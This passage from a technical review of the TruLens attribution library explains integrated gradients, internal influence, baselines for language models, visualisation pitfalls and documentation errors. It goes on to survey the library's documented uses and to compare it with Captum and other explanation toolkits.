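When the upper part is curved, the total depends on the layer at which the user interpolates between baseline and input. Suppose a single hidden unit $y=x^2$ feeds an output $y^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the unit is $2y$. Evenly spaced values of $x$ give an average gradient of $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx=2/3$. The unit changes by 1, so its attribution is 2/3, but the output also changes by 1. Evenly spaced values of $y$ give an average gradient of 1 and therefore the correct total.

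The developers advise leaving the distribution at the input when explaining an internal layer, which corresponds to the 2/3. A user who needs the attributions to add up can instead give `LinearDoi` a cut at the hidden layer, but the points on the resulting line may be combinations of activations that no real input produces.

### Explaining language models

Text needs a different choice because there is nothing halfway between two words. A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with an identifying number. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Averaging two tokens' identifying numbers would give an unrelated token, but a program can move smoothly from one embedding to another.

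TruLens therefore allows the user to choose up to four places in the network. TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization* sets them out as follows for the most complex case:

- The baseline cut is at the tokens, where the user can replace each word with the mask token, which marks a gap.
- The distribution cut is at the embeddings, where the library interpolates between the baseline and the sentence.
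- The attribution cut is at the hidden layer to be explained.
- The cut for the quantity of interest is at the logits, before the softmax.

The first three can coincide but must come in that order, and the last must come after the attribution cut. Someone who only wants to know which words mattered would put the attribution cut at the embeddings.

Lu and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their study of BERT, with the embedding of the mask token as the baseline, reasoning that it is a word with no information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had preferred an embedding of all zeros. They admitted that this isn't a valid input, but argued that it works because unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings after training. With either baseline, the points between it and the actual input correspond to no text, so the library averages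 gradients over inputs that the model never saw in training.

The result has one number for every entry in every embedding, or hundreds per token in BERT. By default, TruLens' display tool for text adds these up to get one number per token. This preserves the total, but large positive and negative numbers can cancel and make an important token look irrelevant.

### Memory and accuracy

The amount of computation grows with the number of points in the distribution. With the default 50 points, a batch of 32 photographs becomes 1,600 images, which the library tries to send through the network together. At 224 × 224 pixels, three colours and four bytes per number, the images alone take up almost a gigabyte, and the hidden activations needed for the gradients take up far more. The setting `rebatch_size` splits the expanded batch into smaller groups, so a value of 64 would give 25 groups. The amount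 of computation stays the same, but the graphics card has to hold only one group at a time.

Using fewer points also saves memory but loses some accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. The default of 50 is therefore a starting point. Even in the worked example, the sum in their paper, which includes the input but not the baseline, gives 7.06 + 3.06 = 10.12 with 50 points. Symmetrically placed points that include both ends would give exactly 10.

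### Drawing the result

In the last step, TruLens' *Visualization Methods* turn the attributions into something a person can read. `Visualizer` draws them as a picture, `HeatmapVisualizer` lays them over the photograph in colour, and `MaskVisualizer` dims the parts of the photograph with low attributions.

The default settings can make an explanation look better than it is. `HeatmapVisualizer` blurs the attributions with a radius of 10, which can turn scattered pixels into a convincing patch. `MaskVisualizer` ignores negative attributions and sets its threshold at the 50th percentile, so it highlights the higher-ranking pixels even if every attribution is tiny. The normalisation options treat each image separately, so the same red can stand for very different values in two photographs, and comparing images requires the attribution values.

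### Where the software departs from the theory

In the 2018 paper, the distribution $P$ can cover a whole class, such as all photographs of sports cars. A TruLens distribution starts from one record, so `attributions()` returns a separate result for each photograph. Influence over a mixture of distributions is the average of the influences over each one, so the user can average these results to get the class-level figure.

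Averaging the results for individual inputs gives the class-level influence only if the quantity of interest is fixed and `multiply_activation` is off. In the worked example, suppose the class consists of $(2,3)$ and $(-2,3)$. The gradients are $(5,2)$ and $(5,-2)$, so the class-level influence is $(5,0)$. With the multiplier on, the two results are $(10,6)$ and $(-10,-6)$, which average to zero, so the consistent effect of $x_1$ disappears.

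Users can also write a new distribution that ignores the record and returns a stored set of photographs. The interface requires only a list of points, which don't have to be near the record.

The documentation has errors that matter more to users than this difference. In the guide to attribution parameters, the developers describe Grad-CAM as averaging over a Gaussian distribution of inputs, so anyone who follows the guide will produce SmoothGrad pictures and call them Grad-CAM. The TruLens reference correctly assigns that distribution to SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM adds no noise. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that takes the gradient of a label's score with respect to the filters of a late convolutional layer and averages over positions to get one weight per filter. It then takes the weighted sum of the filters' activations and discards negative values. A TruLens user could get the weights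 by choosing a point distribution, placing the first cut at that layer and turning the multiplier off, but would have to do the rest by hand.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, differ from integrated gradients in more than how they sample points, contrary to what the guide says. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each input one half. For average gradients multiplied by the inputs 1 and 3 to match the Shapley values, the averages would have to be 1/2 and 1/6. But wherever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, one partial derivative is 1 and the other is 0, so their averages always add up to 1, and no single distribution of interest can produce the Shapley values.

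In the TruLens reference, the developers misstate completeness. They write that integrated-gradients attributions add up to the output, but the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. The two totals are equal only if the baseline's score is zero, as in the worked example. If the baseline scores 0.2 and the input scores 0.9, the correct total is 0.7, and a user who expects 0.9 could wrongly conclude that the calculation needs more points.

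TruEra also wrote in the package description that results have the shape of the model's input, but results for a hidden layer have the shape of that layer. Other mistakes are harmless, such as writing a saliency gradient upside down as $dx/dy$ and describing a quantity of interest as if it were a distribution.

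## Who used TruLens, and how it compares with Captum and other toolkits

There is little public evidence that anyone outside TruEra and Carnegie Mellon relied on TruLens to explain neural networks. In its 2021 announcement, TruEra said the library was already used in many real applications, such as classifying damage for insurance claims, detecting malicious speech and recommending products, but it named no customers and reported no results. On the library's website, TruEra made the narrower claim that it had used TruLens itself on image, language and time-series models, which is probably true, though outsiders can't check it.

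### Documented uses

Most documented uses of TruLens are by the people who built it. On 14 August 2021, four days after the announcement, six of them taught a three-hour online tutorial at KDD, a data-mining conference. The programme for the tutorial, *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness* (2021), includes a TruLens demonstration, and the presenters supplied notebooks for PyTorch and Keras. In December the same six and Ricardo Shih of TruEra gave a demonstration at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) describes an interactive application, built on the library, that the audience could use to explore several trained models.

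The group's research is weaker evidence. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, calculated their attributions with Captum and used TruLens only to draw the heatmaps. All three had contributed to TruLens, but they did not explain why they used a competing library for the main calculation.

At least one outside study, on Alzheimer's disease, clearly used TruLens. *Enabling uncertainty estimation in neural networks through weight perturbation* describes a network that classified brain images with an accuracy of 0.86 before the researchers added their uncertainty method. They then used TruLens' version of integrated gradients to find the regions that mattered most. They blurred the attributions in three dimensions, kept the top 5%, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. They presumably perturbed the weights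 between runs, because an unchanged network would give the same answer every time. Integrated gradients is a standard method that other libraries also offer, and the researchers did not need internal influence.

There is even less evidence that the original library was used in teaching. Datta helped teach a Stanford course on trustworthy machine learning in spring 2021, and Stanford listed explanations as one of the course's four main topics, but the course page doesn't mention TruLens. By autumn 2023, Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* included TruLens, but this was the later tool for evaluating language-model applications. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the original library, but the entry repeats TruEra's own description and doesn't show that anyone used it.

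GitHub stars and download counts don't reliably show how many people used the explanation library. TruEra kept it in the same repository as the evaluation tool, so the stars cover both, and current downloads of `trulens` are for the evaluation tool. Downloads from before the split are more informative, but some probably came from people who wanted the evaluation tool and installed the wrong package.

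### Conceptual soundness and robustness

Datta and colleagues built their demonstration around conceptual soundness, the extent to which a model uses features that suit its task. For example, a dog classifier is conceptually sound if it relies on the shape of the dog's head rather than the lawn in the picture. An attribution method can help a person judge whether a classifier is sound.

Datta and colleagues (2021) argued that a model can't be conceptually sound unless it is robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change the model's output. Their slides give the example of an altered image of a dog that a model labels "sports car". The alteration leaves the dog's head, ears and fur as they were, so if the label changes, the model must depend on something else.

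Datta and colleagues consider robustness necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them could withstand every small alteration to an image and still be unsound, so they wanted explanations as well.

The argument depends on the assumption that a feature people can't see is unsuitable for the task. On its page for the demonstration, TruEra (2021) recommended a well-known paper whose title suggests a problem with this assumption, *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features*. Faint patterns can be real regularities that help a model predict the right label. Relying on them is plainly a weakness if someone may tamper with the input, but it is less obviously wrong in a medical scan, where a texture too faint for a doctor to notice might be a sign of disease.

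### Explanations of standard and robust networks

The demonstration compared explanations of networks trained with and without a robust objective, which penalises a network for changing its answer when its input is altered slightly. Wang and colleagues measured this difference on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, using two versions of the classifier ResNet50. Each photograph had a box around the labelled object, and they calculated the share of total positive attribution that fell inside it.

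| Method | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | .47 | .60 |
| SmoothGrad | .55 | .62 |
| Integrated gradients | .50 | .65 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | .54 | .74 |

The robust network scored higher with every method, but it did no better on another measure, the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attributions. Integrated gradients scored .34 on the standard network and .33 on the robust one. The positive pixels therefore covered the object about equally well on both networks, but a larger share of their total value was inside the box on the robust one.

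Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network switches from one label to another. Let $x'$ be the boundary point closest to the input $x$, let $n$ be the gradient there, and let $g(x)$ be the saliency map at the input. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance in this region, then

$$\lVert n-g(x)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

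Robust training tends to make $\lambda$ smaller, so the saliency map becomes a better guide to what would change the label. In the experiment, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for the standard ImageNet network and 0.41 for the robust one. However, the distance would also shrink if the robust network's gradients were smaller but pointed in no better a direction.

Wang and colleagues' boundary-based method, in the last row of the table, is integrated gradients with a nearby adversarial example as the baseline. A TruLens user could implement it by passing that baseline to `LinearDoi`. Finding the closest adversarial example exactly is impractical for large networks, so the researchers ran several attacks and used the closest example they found.

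They also showed how much an ordinary baseline can affect an explanation. In one photograph of a black dog and a white dog, integrated gradients with a black baseline attributed the label "Labrador retriever" to the white dog, while the boundary-based method attributed it to the black dog. A further experiment supported the boundary-based result.

The box scores don't measure whether an explanation is faithful. If a network relies on the background, a correct explanation should score badly. A higher score for the robust network could mean that it relies more on the object, that the gradients describe it better, or both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others include too much background.

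### Why a convincing picture can mislead

In 2018 researchers proposed "sanity checks" for saliency methods. They replaced a network's learnt weights with random ones and checked whether the explanation changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values when calculating gradients, produced nearly the same pictures afterwards, so those pictures depended little on what the network had learnt. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a network, and its output looked much like a saliency map.

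TruLens doesn't use guided backpropagation for its core measure, and a plain gradient does depend on the weights, but multiplying by the input creates a similar risk. If a bright dog stands against a black background and the baseline is black, integrated gradients gives every background pixel zero, whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network produces a dog-shaped picture. TruLens multiplies by default, so it is worth repeating an explanation on a network with random weights before trusting its outline. The same check would help with the Alzheimer's images, because keeping the top 5% of attributions always highlights some region of the brain.

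Later work, including the near-chance results that Bilodeau and colleagues got on images, has strengthened the warning. The demonstration, however, suggests that a poor picture may reveal a poor model, and the KDD presenters argued that many apparent faults in explanations come from a lack of robustness in the model. They may well be right about some of these faults, but the fact that a robust network's explanation looks better is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

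Captum, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch, includes two numerical checks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Captum*, added them because visual explanations can mislead and are hard to evaluate. The first, infidelity, tests whether attributions predict the effect of changing the input. For a vector of attributions $\phi$ and random changes $I$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

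A low value means that the predicted and actual changes agree. The second, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. A low value is usually better, but a method that ignored the model and gave every input the same explanation would score zero. Neither number is enough to show that an explanation is right.

### TruLens and Captum compared

Captum supports only PyTorch but does much more there. The entries for TruLens below refer to the original explanation library.

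| | TruLens | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras | PyTorch |
| Methods | Gradient-based | Gradient-based, perturbation-based and others |
| Checks on explanations | None built in | Infidelity and maximum sensitivity |
| Large jobs | Splits batches to save memory | Splits batches and can share work among GPUs |
| Language models | User chooses the layers and baseline | Ready-made tools for explaining prompts |
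| Latest known release | 0.13.4, July 2023 | 0.9.0, available by July 2026 |

The perturbation methods are the most important addition. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* include feature ablation, which replaces part of the input and measures the change in output, and occlusion, which does the same with rectangular regions of an image. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. These methods measure the effects of larger changes directly, so they can detect a feature whose gradient is zero because the score has levelled off. They are slower when there are many features, and the result depends on the replacement value.

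Captum also offers conductance, an alternative to internal influence, so a PyTorch user can compare the two measures on their own model. A TruLens user would have to implement conductance themselves. Captum has other tools that look for the training examples that influenced a prediction, or test whether a network uses a concept that the user supplies.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the speedup from additional GPUs. With eight GPUs instead of one, integrated gradients ran 2.8 times as fast on an image classifier, using 2,990 points, and 4.2 times as fast on a network that divides images into regions. Feature ablation on the classifier ran 6.4 times as fast.

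Captum kept adding methods while work on TruLens' explanation library faded. In September 2021, a month after TruLens' public release, Meta (2021) added layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.7.0 introduced tools for language models. In one example, a prompt gives a person's name, home and job, and the user supplies alternatives, such as "doctor" for "lawyer". Captum then estimates how much each detail affected the model's response. Version 0.8.0, released around March 2025, added more gradient methods for language models.

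Captum's maintainers retired Captum Insights, the library's interactive display, after version 0.8.0, and version 0.9.0 requires at least Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3. Still, a PyTorch user starting a project now has little reason to choose TruLens over Captum, which has current releases and a wider range of methods.

### Two classes called `InternalInfluence`

Captum credits the 2018 paper by Leino and colleagues for its `InternalInfluence` class, but the class implements only one version of their measure. It always averages gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input, with zero as the default baseline, and never multiplies by the activations. The TruLens class of the same name lets the user choose the distribution over which gradients are averaged, and it multiplies by the activations by default. The two classes can therefore give different results on the same network.

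A TruLens user can match Captum by choosing `LinearDoi` with the same baseline and setting `multiply_activation=False`. Small differences may remain because Captum's default method, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, places and weights its 50 points differently. For the earlier example $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2+2x_1$, Gauss–Legendre quadrature gives the exact averages of 3.5 and 1.

The quantity of interest is easier to change in Captum than the distribution, because the user can pass any function of the model's output. The following code compares "sports car" with "convertible" at the layer `conv4_1`, assuming the usual PyTorch version of VGG16:

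```python
from captum.attr import InternalInfluence

def difference(images):
    scores = vgg16(images)
    return scores[:, 817] - scores[:, 511]

method = InternalInfluence(difference, vgg16.features[17])
influences = method.attribute(photos)
```

The usual preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, which makes the zero baseline here a greyish image rather than a black one. Captum's class has no setting for a Gaussian distribution or a stored set of photographs, so the user would have to write that part. Datta and colleagues claimed in their slides that TruLens was more flexible than other explanation libraries. That is fair for averaging gradients over different sets of points, but Captum offered far more methods.

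### Was TruLens the only library of its kind?

TruEra claimed in 2021 that TruLens was the only library with a uniform API, or one common set of commands, for explaining TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras models. The claim holds against several similar toolkits. *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presented a library that gave many attribution methods a common interface, but at publication it worked only with Keras running on TensorFlow. Kokhlikyan and colleagues judged that DeepExplain and Alibi had insufficient support for PyTorch. According to Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* guide, that method may require the TensorFlow version of Alibi.

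The SHAP package is a stronger counterexample because it already had a gradient-based explainer that accepted models from all three frameworks, though only for SHAP's own kind of attribution. LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any framework. TruEra's claim is defensible only if it means a library that offers several gradient-based methods and explains hidden units as well as inputs. Covering three frameworks is also less impressive than it sounds, because most Keras models in 2021 ran on TensorFlow.

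Later tools such as DLBacktrace also work across frameworks. *A meta-tool for cross-framework access to PyTorch and Tensorflow visualisation methods* describes MetaNNvis, which takes a different approach from TruLens. MetaNNvis lets users apply Captum's methods to TensorFlow 2 models, and methods from a Keras library to PyTorch models. The packages it requires suggest that it translates the model from one framework to the other. This would avoid rewriting the attribution methods, but it would depend on the translation working.

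Uber had models in both TensorFlow and PyTorch. Its engineers built an integrated-gradients system around existing open-source libraries and credited Alibi and Captum, presumably using Alibi for TensorFlow and Captum for PyTorch. They wrote a wrapper that prepares the inputs and selects the output to explain, much as TruLens does. Many of Uber's models turn categories, such as payment methods, into embeddings, so the engineers also had to extend the system to calculate attributions at internal layers.

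Uber reported that one team found a feature with no importance in training had become dominant in live use, and traced this to a fault in the data pipeline. The engineers also altered the features that each method ranked highest, and found that performance fell more with the features chosen by integrated gradients than with those chosen by SHAP or LIME. Splitting the work among many processors cut the running time by more than 80% in some cases.

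Uber needed a tool that supported two frameworks, internal layers and a choice of output, which is close to what TruLens was designed for. Uber's engineers didn't mention TruLens, so it is unclear whether they rejected it or never considered it.
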